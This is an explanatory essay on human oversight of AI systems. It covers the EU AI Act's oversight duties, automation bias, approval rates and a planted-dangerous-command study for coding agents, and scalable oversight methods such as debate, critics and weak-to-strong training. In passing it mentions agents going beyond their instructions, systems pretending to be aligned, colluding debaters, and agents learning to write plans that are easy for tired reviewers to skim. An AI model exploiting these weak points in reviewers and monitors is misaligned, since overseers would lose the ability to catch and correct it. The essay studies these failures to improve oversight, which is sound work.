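The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
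- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

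The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Time is the only column in the table that is not listed in either provision, although it could count as support.

None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and policing must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Systems built into products such as medical devices and toys must comply from 2 August 2028. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design later changes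 significantly, but a separate rule covers systems intended for public authorities.

Telling people about automation bias may do little to reduce it. A recruiter who knows about the bias may still rely on an AI system's ranking of candidates if she has 300 applications to finish that day. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act puts too much weight on developers and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. They also expect the duty to make people aware of it to be hard to enforce.

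The policy scholar Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and found that they expect people to do things that the evidence suggests they mostly cannot. Such policies can legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the official who has the final say. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before they adopt the algorithm.

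In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares human operators like that official to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, and this protects the technology's reputation. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

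Neither argument shows that oversight is useless. Article 14 requires systems that people can oversee "effectively", and a regulator could enforce that by demanding test results. But the article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a company might try to comply by providing a stop button, a manual and a training course.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

Operators in factories and power stations struggled to catch the errors of automated systems long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a process because they consider operators unreliable, then leave operators the tasks that could not be automated, including taking over when the automation fails. Operators get worse at these tasks because they rarely practise them. Even a highly motivated person cannot effectively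 watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. And if a computer makes the decisions because it can weigh more factors faster than operators can, they cannot check those decisions in real time.

Experiments have since measured automation bias directly. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave people a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that pointed out events they had to respond to. When the aid missed an event, people using it responded 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for people who had the same instruments but no aid. People with the aid also followed wrong advice that the instruments contradicted.

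Expertise helps people catch a system's errors, but even experts miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of scans correctly and very experienced ones 82 percent. When it was wrong, these figures fell to 20 and 46 percent.

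These studies isolate the cases in which the machine is wrong. A good machine is usually right, so a person who trusts it too much may still do better overall than she would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that on average people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed more promise. Combinations tended to gain when the person alone was better than the AI, and to lose when the AI alone was better.

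A small example shows how both averages can hold. Suppose a doctor is right 80 percent of the time and a system 90 percent, and she replaces a random fifth of its answers with her own. The result is right

0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 = 88 percent

of the time, which is better than the doctor and worse than the system. To beat the system, she has to overrule it mainly when it is wrong.

The meta-analysis covers experiments published up to mid-2023, before AI agents were in wide use. Average accuracy is also not the only reason to have an overseer. A hospital might accept a few extra small mistakes if its doctors reliably stopped the rare fatal one, but the results on wrong suggestions give reason to doubt that they would.

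### What an approval rate shows

Users of programming agents approve most of what the agents ask permission to do. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its agent Claude Code accept 93 percent of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report an approval rate of about 99 percent for OpenAI's agent Codex, but there a second AI agent gives the approvals in place of the user.

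A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99 percent. Two reviewers who each refuse 30 of these requests have the same approval rate, 97 percent, even if one reads everything and the other reads nothing and refuses at random. If the first refuses nine harmful requests and 21 harmless ones that she doesn't want, she lets one harmful request through. The second lets through nearly all ten.

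The rise from 93 to 97 percent also does not show that users became less careful, because the agent may have made fewer bad requests. But with a 97 percent approval rate, users must have approved some harmful requests if more than 3 percent of all requests were harmful.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3 percent of its permission requests, which Anthropic sees as another sign that people approve requests out of habit. People clearly pay some attention to plans. But a programmer may reject a plan because she prefers a different approach, so the 39 percent figure does not measure how many dangers users catch either.

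Approval rates also leave out actions that no one was asked to approve. About half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts switched off.

### One dangerous command

Measuring whether people catch harmful requests requires knowing which requests are harmful. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. If the tester approved it, nothing dangerous ran.

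The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a model that decides whether to block an action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. These included 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed. Blocking every command that either rejected would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent, so the testers would have added little. This resembles the meta-analysis, in which people perform better with help from a better system but add little to that system's performance or make it worse.

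The testers also caught fewer commands as a session went on, refusing about 17 percent early in the session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit could explain this decline, but not why they missed about 83 percent at the start.

The study has weaknesses. The testers may have been less careful than a programmer with a live customer database, because a bad command in the test environment could not damage anything of theirs. Anthropic also used the result to justify making automatic review the default in its own product. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated and the bad commands were meant to be obvious, which should have made the testers more likely to catch them.

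Anthropic's figures from real use suggest the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with automatic review. But users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Its earlier tests support this advice, since the classifier missed 17 percent of a small set of real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions.

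### A thousand requests

A reviewer's results depend on how many requests she reads and how well she judges those she reads. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and she recognises 90 percent of the harmful requests that she actually reads. If she reads them all, she catches nine and one gets through. If she reads a random 30 percent, she catches

10 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 2.7,

so about seven get through.

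The reviewer's error rate on harmful requests has risen from 10 to 73 percent, though she is no less skilled. In the off-switch game, deferring to a person was worthwhile only while that person's errors stayed below a threshold, and a reviewer's errors can rise above such a threshold just because she is busy.

The testers caught 13.6 percent in the test with the planted command, which the same formula can explain in different ways. They might have read about 15 percent of the prompts and judged nine in ten of those correctly, or read every prompt and failed to understand most of the commands. In the first case they needed fewer prompts, and in the second, clearer prompts or more expertise. The decline during the session suggests that attention was part of the problem, because their understanding of the commands would not have worsened in an afternoon.

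### Interrupting instead of approving

Experienced users seem to move from approving actions to watching for trouble. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with about 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent but monitor it differently.

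This is plausible, but an interruption does not always mean that someone caught an error. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction, at 32 percent. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user had enough help to carry on alone. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. We can't test either interpretation without knowing how many turns needed an interruption.

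Monitoring also depends on how long the agent works. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, short enough for a person to watch. By early January, the longest turns, about one in a thousand, ran for more than 45 minutes, well past Bainbridge's half-hour. Among customers who build their own products on Anthropic's models, humans had some involvement in 87 percent of an agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex, so people were least involved in the work that is hardest to check. Anthropic notes that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

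### Do agents wear their overseers down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that these problems get worse with use, because overseeing an agent erodes the attention, judgement and expertise it requires. They also say that current products contribute to this. A user has to pursue her own goal while approving actions, following a many-step plan, and reading explanations faster than anyone can absorb them. She copes by taking shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

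The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly reported becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts, and sometimes skipping review under pressure. A product that learns from past approvals what to allow in future could therefore treat approvals given because of tiredness or a deadline as signs of trust.

Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could become a feedback loop. A tired overseer approves plans that are fluent and easy to skim. If developers treat her approvals as evidence of success and train on them, the agent learns to write confident summaries and simplified plans, which make careful oversight even harder. This would be the same process that produces sycophancy, with the overseer also acting as a rater. They present the full loop as a possibility, not as something anyone has observed.

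The evidence for their wider claim is mixed. There is good evidence that people lose attention during a session. Lasting loss of skill is harder to show, and some of the studies they cite involve other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) provides some of the better evidence. It studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, the share of patients in whom they found a growth fell from 28.4 percent before its introduction to 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the fall.

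One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. The rise in interruptions among experienced users is some evidence of adaptation, but it cannot show whether those users catch more errors.

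Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies beyond better screens. Developers could have users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or ask them at important moments what assumption their approval rests on. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, and drop productivity targets that discourage careful checking. They could also separate the overseer from anyone who benefits when the agent gets its approval, which would rule out the most common arrangement today. Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike products that make them think harder.

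### Fewer requests

The simplest response to approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who sees five requests with one who has reached her three-hundredth, and argues that referring more actions to people can be less safe than referring fewer. On this view, human attention is limited, and developers have to decide which actions people should review.

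*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to do this. The software blocks some actions outright, allows low-risk ones automatically, and sends the rest to a person. It sorts actions by how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. In the shop, the agent could correct a spelling mistake on its own, but would have to ask before emailing every customer.

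Such sorting can greatly reduce the number of approval requests. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval, but only three did with the AI reviewer. Irreversible actions also seem to be rare. Anthropic estimated that they make up 0.8 percent of the actions its customers' agents take, or eight in 1,000, which one person could read carefully. But Anthropic judged each action in isolation, so it would have missed harm from a sequence of reversible steps.

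Suppose a filter forwards 50 of the 1,000 requests, including eight of the ten harmful ones, and the reviewer reads all 50. She catches 7.2 of the harmful requests and 2.8 get through, whereas 7.3 got through when she read a random 30 percent. If the filter forwarded only three of the harmful requests, she would do no better than she did with the random sample, however carefully she read. Her record would look excellent in both cases, because she never sees the harmful requests that the filter misses.

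The content of the remaining requests also matters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agent platforms that let people do more than approve or reject an action. Amazon's, for instance, can hand control back to a person who changes the details of an action before it goes ahead. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage more when they have a real choice to make. But attackers can exploit a short list of requests too, and the same report cites work at Google DeepMind on attacks that show reviewers a harmless-looking summary.

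### Planted errors

An organisation can estimate what share of mistakes its overseers catch by planting some and counting how many they find, as Anthropic did. An approval rate doesn't provide this estimate. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating missed planted mistakes as a sign that an overseer needs a break, a different task or more training.

Judging one reviewer takes many planted errors. If she catches 14 of 20, her estimated rate is 70 percent, but the standard error is about 10 points, so her true rate could easily be between 50 and 90 percent. Anthropic's test used a single command per tester, which measured the group well but provided almost no information about any individual. Planting 100 errors would halve the uncertainty. But if only 10 of the reviewer's 1,000 real requests are harmful, the planted errors would raise the number of harmful requests she sees from 10 to 110,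 which might keep her more alert than in ordinary work.

The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. A reviewer who catches every obvious delete command may still approve the shared folder with the customer list. If her pay depends on her score, she has a reason to learn what planted errors look like, which is another example of Goodhart's law. Mitchell and colleagues raise this problem and add that employers could use the monitoring to surveil workers. These are reasons to keep the results out of performance reviews, but not to stop planting errors, since there are few other ways to discover that nobody is reading the prompts.

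### Practice without the AI

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if they can't. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the same for people who oversee agents. A programmer might write some of her own code every week, and a doctor might read some scans without AI suggestions.

Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, so expertise is worth preserving. Even so, they erred in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. Practice maintains the skill to recognise a bad command, but it doesn't ensure that people keep reading the prompts after hundreds of them, and Mitchell and colleagues offer no trial in which practice improved the oversight of agents.

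Having staff practise without the system also costs money, because the organisation bought it to save those hours. The cost is highest for beginners, who have no existing skill to maintain. A programmer who learns with an agent from the first day may never be able to tell when its code is wrong, so an employer who wants her to oversee it later has to pay her to work without it first, which is slower.

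## Can AI help people judge work they cannot check alone?

Some work is too long or too technical for anyone to check unaided. Scalable oversight is a family of methods that use AI to help people supervise such work. The AI gives people a better basis for judging the work, but they make the final decision. Supporters of human control offer these methods as their main reply to the objection that human judgement is too weak.

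Voudouris and colleagues name five bottlenecks in human supervision. A town councillor who has to approve an AI system's 300-page plan for a flood barrier could face all five.

| Bottleneck | How it might affect the councillor |
|---|---|
| Biased and context-sensitive judgement | She trusts the plan more because it looks professional |
| Plural and contested values | Farmers and shopkeepers disagree about whose land should flood |
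| Limited attention and throughput | She has one evening to read it |
| Limited counterfactual reasoning | She can't picture what the river would do with a different barrier |
| Expertise-limited verification | She can't check the hydraulic calculations |

An AI helper can help most with the last three, because it can summarise the plan, compare alternatives and explain a calculation. It may also counteract some biases. It cannot settle whose land should flood, although it can point out that the plan includes that choice.

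### Breaking a task into parts

The councillor can replace the question she can't answer with smaller ones, such as how high the river has risen in the past century, how high the barrier is, and where the diverted water goes. An AI system answers each of these, and she combines the answers into a verdict.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this into a training method called iterated amplification:

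1. A person splits a question into subquestions.
2. Copies of the current model answer them.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains to give that answer directly, without the intermediate steps.
5. The improved model answers harder subquestions in the next round.

At first the copies answer at random, so the person does all the work. Later she mostly coordinates them. To save her time, a second model learns to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers.

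The experiments did not test the method's assumption that people can divide hard questions into easier ones. They used five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and a fixed algorithm divided the problems in place of a person. The model learned to solve them almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to divide a problem, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. Teaching a system to divide a problem can therefore require far fewer examples than teaching it the solution, but somebody has to know how to divide the problem.

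### Using one system to help train the next

Recursive reward modelling applies the same idea to ratings. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training a first agent with an ordinary reward model, on a task that a person can judge alone. That agent then helps the person judge a second agent's work, the second helps with a third, and so on.

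For example, a person who wants to train an agent to write fantasy novels would have to read every novel before scoring it. AI helpers could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how each character develops. Each helper's job is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could judge whether the helper had done it well.

The proposal assumes that judging a result is usually easier than producing it, which is plausible for many tasks. For example, finding a route that visits every town on a map exactly once can take a lot of work, but anyone can check a proposed route quickly. Leike and colleagues note that the assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer is as hard as giving it. They think it holds if the system also has to explain its answer.

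The person also has to assess everything that matters. If nobody asks where the diverted water goes, the next agent may learn to design barriers that flood the neighbouring village. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent propose what to assess and another look for omissions.

They do not show whether mistakes build up from one agent to the next. Suppose each round of training turns 5 percent of the remaining correct judgements into wrong ones. After ten rounds, about 40 percent are wrong. But if each round also corrects half of the existing mistakes, the error rate never reaches 10 percent. The person does a smaller share of the checking each round, so she becomes less likely to notice which is happening.

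### Critics

A helper can also look for faults in a finished answer. The person reads the answer and the criticism, checks whether the fault is real, and then judges the answer. This only requires faults to be easier to confirm than to find. A programmer might miss a bug in 2,000 lines of code but recognise it immediately when somebody points to the line. OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) applied this idea to code.

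But critics can raise false alarms. Suppose 20 of 100 programs contain a bug, and a critic reports a fault in 16 of those and in 24 of the 80 sound ones. Of its 40 reports, 24 (60%) are wrong. A reviewer who trusts every report will reject more good programs than bad ones. Checking every report would mean studying 40 programs.

The critic also has to be better than the person at judging the work. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) cites a study from the same year in which debate without special training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Even then, a critic that is rewarded for convincing the person has an incentive to make weak objections sound strong, unless an opponent can rebut them.

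### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems by having them debate each other. Two systems receive the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a person then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One system's gain is the other's loss. Because the debates are a form of training, the finished system can answer questions without a debate. As in RLHF, a reward model can stand in for the person in most of the debates.

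In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this single line of argument until one side has no reply. She doesn't need to think of the passport problem herself or hear every argument about both places.

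The method rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". An example shows why this could be true. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below 1,048,576, a range too large for the judge to check. She must also state how many there are in each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of those counts is false too, and Bob points to it. She then has to split that half in the same way, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check.

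Irving and colleagues prove a general version. With perfect play, a judge who can only make quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with modest memory, even if solving them takes an astronomically long time. A judge who only checks single answers is limited to problems such as finding the route through every town. Irving and colleagues describe this as an analogy, because people are not reliable algorithms and training may never produce perfect play.

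The first experiment used a machine as the judge. It saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and it named the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. Two debaters who could see the whole image, one honest and one lying, then took turns choosing the pixels. The honest debater won 88.9 percent of the time when the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, and 74.4 percent when the liar could change its answer. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not invent them, which helped the honest debater. Most arguments in words have no such limit.

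### People as judges

Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they wanted to hear, and early tests did not resolve this. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments from 2022 in which short debates did not help people answer questions about long texts. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when only the debaters could see the text. When the debaters had no such private information, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate had no consistent advantage over a judge simply answering the question. The success in Khan's study may therefore have come partly from the evidence the debaters quoted.

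Two newer studies asked people for their opinion before and after a debate. Both also tested a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, which was correct about half the time. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life, and arranged for roughly half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

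| Study | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after talking to one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, debate helped mainly by keeping people from being talked out of correct answers. Judges with mainstream views gave up a correct answer in 8.6 percent of debates, compared with 22.9 percent of sessions with the adviser.

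Whether debate works better than a single adviser depends on how often the adviser argues for the truth. Figures from Rahman and colleagues imply that people ended up right in about 84 percent of sessions when it did and 37 percent when it did not. If people responded the same way to an adviser that argued for the truth 80 percent of the time, they would be right in about 75 percent of cases, more often than with debate. The two methods would do equally well if the adviser argued for the truth about 70 percent of the time. Debate is therefore most useful when people have little reason to trust a single adviser, for example because its training rewarded misleading answers.

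The gain in the newer study is larger, but it starts from a low base. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which would put the margin of error on the final 57.6 percent at about ten percentage points. Debate clearly improved the judges' answers, but the result does not show that they could do better than guessing, which is right half the time when there are two options. Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit extends to related questions the debate did not cover. Accuracy on those rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but their own statistical test does not rule out chance.

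Groups did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 percent when several people judged a debate and their votes were weighted differently. Discussion among judges was riskier because, in panels of similar judges, the only judge with the right answer gave it up more often than the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it.

AI judges did not reliably benefit from debate. In one test, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though the fall could be due to chance. So a developer who replaces human judges with a weaker model to save money can't assume that debate will still help.

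### Debate as training

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, but the debaters in these studies had not been trained to debate. An earlier paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), reported that such training made judges more accurate in a setting where only the debaters could see the full text. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* trained models with AI judges and found that the main benefit appears gradually during training, as debate keeps the judge harder to exploit than a fixed reward model. But Carro and colleagues cite another study from 2026 in which training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning and also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

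*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which success rates fell in all four as the supervised system became stronger. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between system and judge.

A contest between advisers may not be the best way to help a weak judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has two advisers work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that the judge can verify. It reports that this improved judges' accuracy by an average of 12.9 percent. The method seems promising for honest advisers who disagree, but it removes the protection a judge gets when each adviser wants to expose the other.

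### People write the principles, an AI applies them

A cheaper option is to train on feedback from an AI rater that follows principles written by people. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this approach in 2022 and called the list of principles a constitution. In their work, the AI judged harmlessness while people still judged helpfulness. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) calls the model being trained the generator and the model that judges it the evaluator.

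In 2026, Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec for its own. Both companies use these documents to guide training and to tell the public how the models should behave. People still decide what the documents say, which principle comes first when two conflict, and whether the AI's judgments match what they meant.

That last task is easy to neglect. For example, a user might ask for a ten-day fasting plan when one principle protects users' freedom to make their own decisions and another protects them from serious harm. The evaluator has to favour one principle, and it will probably favour the same one in thousands of similar conversations, even if no author considered fasting. Somebody who reads a sample of its verdicts can notice this and rewrite the principles. The approach therefore gives a few authors and auditors much of the influence that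 many raters used to share.

AI feedback also depends on the evaluator being capable enough to judge the generator. Dung and Mai report that it has worked when the evaluator and generator came from the same starting model, but they knew of no demonstration that it works when the evaluator is much weaker than the generator.

### Can a weak teacher train a strong student?

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens when the supervisor is weaker than the system and has no help. A small model, standing in for the human supervisor, labelled examples with some mistakes, and a larger model trained on those labels. The hypothesis of weak-to-strong generalisation is that the larger model will outperform the small one instead of merely copying it, because it already has abilities that the labels only need to bring out.

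The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60, the student 75, and the same student trained on correct labels 90, training has recovered half the gap. Dung and Mai report that the students often beat their teachers, though not on every task. The effect was stronger when training encouraged the student to rely on its own predictions.

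Consistent mistakes do more harm than random ones because the student model may learn to repeat them. *EnsemW2S* (2025) improved results by combining several weak supervisors, which should help with mistakes they do not share.

These experiments are encouraging, but researchers can measure success only because the correct labels are available. If people supervise a system more capable than they are, nobody can calculate the 90 in the example or know how much of the gap training has recovered. Developers would have to infer it from results on easier tasks.

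### Different mistakes

Another way to strengthen human judgement is to combine it with an AI system's. If a person and a system make mistakes on different questions, combining their answers could be more accurate than relying on either alone, which researchers call complementarity. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, looked for it in 3,957 questions relevant to oversight, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or a model is lying. They collected judgements from 416 people and used the most common of three answers as the human verdict.

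Without help, people were right 62.5 percent of the time and an Anthropic Sonnet model 65.3 percent. Their answers fell into four groups:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

A referee who always knew whether to believe the person or the AI would have been right whenever at least one of them was, which was 78.0 percent of the time. People can therefore contribute a good deal even where the AI is slightly better on average.

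Shi and colleagues then gave people two kinds of help. In one, the AI offered three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, it divided the task into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7 percent with the first method and 64.5 percent with the second. People agreed with the AI more often when it was right, but on questions it got wrong, their accuracy fell from about 36 percent to about 21 percent with either method.

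The details suggest why. On the lying task, when the AI's top answer was wrong but another of its three was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11 percent of the time. The second method was meant to leave uncertain parts to people, but on one large dataset the AI filled in 96 percent of them. Results also varied widely. Both methods raised accuracy by over 30 points on questions about bias, but the list of answers lowered it by 26 points on one set of factual questions, perhaps because the helper could not search the web. These figures compare groups, and Shi and colleagues do not claim that the help caused every difference.

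They also looked for a practical substitute for the perfect referee, such as accepting whichever answer came with more confidence. Across 260 combinations of task and method, even the best rule for each did 0.3 points worse on average than using the better of the two sources. Neither people's confidence nor the AI's distinguished right answers from wrong ones well enough.

These results are a serious problem for the kind of AI assistance people usually imagine, but less so for AI that supplies evidence. Shi and colleagues point to an earlier finding that people relied on AI more sensibly when it gave them search results without a verdict. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people assisted by an AI that was usually right, and finds that useful help is difficult to design. If the councillor sees the river records before the AI's conclusion, she at least has a chance to reach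 a different one.

### Parts that still need judgement

Dividing a task helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that experts will still disagree about some parts. They consider a future in which AI agents do much of the research needed to decide whether the next system is safe to release. Part of that decision might be judging how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed test model reveals about the real one. This cannot be calculated, and a wrong answer could undermine the whole assessment.

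Their second objection is about how the parts combine. Suppose ten papers each provide evidence that a system is safe. If they are independent, the combined evidence is strong. But if all ten depend on the same theory of how such systems behave, and that theory is wrong, they can all be wrong. The councillor has the same problem if three separate studies approve the barrier using the same faulty rainfall record. Each study may be done correctly, and a helper that checks them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

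Bowkis and colleagues accept that breaking up a task is still useful when the remaining judgements are easier than the original one. How often that is true in safety research is an open question. In most sciences, experiments eventually expose a bad judgement, as they did with the ether that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. In safety research, a bad judgement might not be exposed until a dangerous system has been released.

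### When the helper makes the same mistake

An AI helper may fail on the same questions as the system it checks, especially if the two share training data, methods or parameters. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of their two AI models, compared with 0.41 between the errors of people and a model.

Suppose one model answers questions and a second checks the answers. Each is wrong on 10 percent of questions, and the checker approves any mistake it would have made itself. If their errors are independent, both fail on 1 percent of questions. A correlation of 0.41 between their errors raises this to 4.7 percent, and a correlation of 0.60 raises it to 6.4 percent. The checker still catches some mistakes, but far fewer than its own accuracy suggests. This is also a reason to keep a person among the checkers, provided that the assistance she receives does not make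 her errors more like the AI's.

Whole methods can also share weaknesses. If ten safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time, all ten will fail at once in one case in ten billion if their failures are independent, but in one case in ten if they always fail together. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. They judged RLHF, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training vulnerable to almost all the same conditions, including sudden jumps in capability and systems that only pretend to be aligned. They judged debate better against pretence, because an opposing debater has an incentive to expose it, but debate would fail if the two debaters colluded.

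This analysis is exploratory, by its own description, and rests on argument rather than measurement. Some of its entries are debatable. For example, it rates iterated amplification as resistant to deception and collusion, but its discussion concedes that models working on different parts of a task might deceive and collude. The analysis is still right that a developer who uses three methods with the same weakness has much less protection than three methods with different weaknesses would give.

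### Checking the helper

People who need an AI helper to check a system's work may not be able to check the helper either, and adding a second helper raises the same problem. Recursive reward modelling addresses this by giving each helper an easier job than the system it checks, until the last job is easy enough for a person to judge unaided. Debate instead gives each of two AI systems a reason to point out the other's errors. Both methods depend on assumptions that may be false for a particular task.

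Developers can test an AI helper on questions that experts can answer but its users cannot. In a method called sandwiching, non-experts use an AI system to try to match the experts' performance. For instance, if doctors know the right diagnoses, researchers can measure whether people without medical training catch more wrong diagnoses with the helper than without it. They should separately count the cases in which the helper is wrong, because people may catch fewer errors in those cases even if they catch more overall.

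A good result shows that the method works up to the level of the experts. To test it beyond that level, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects that finished after the AI's training data ends. The testers then know how the research turned out, while the AI and the people it assists must judge it as an open question.
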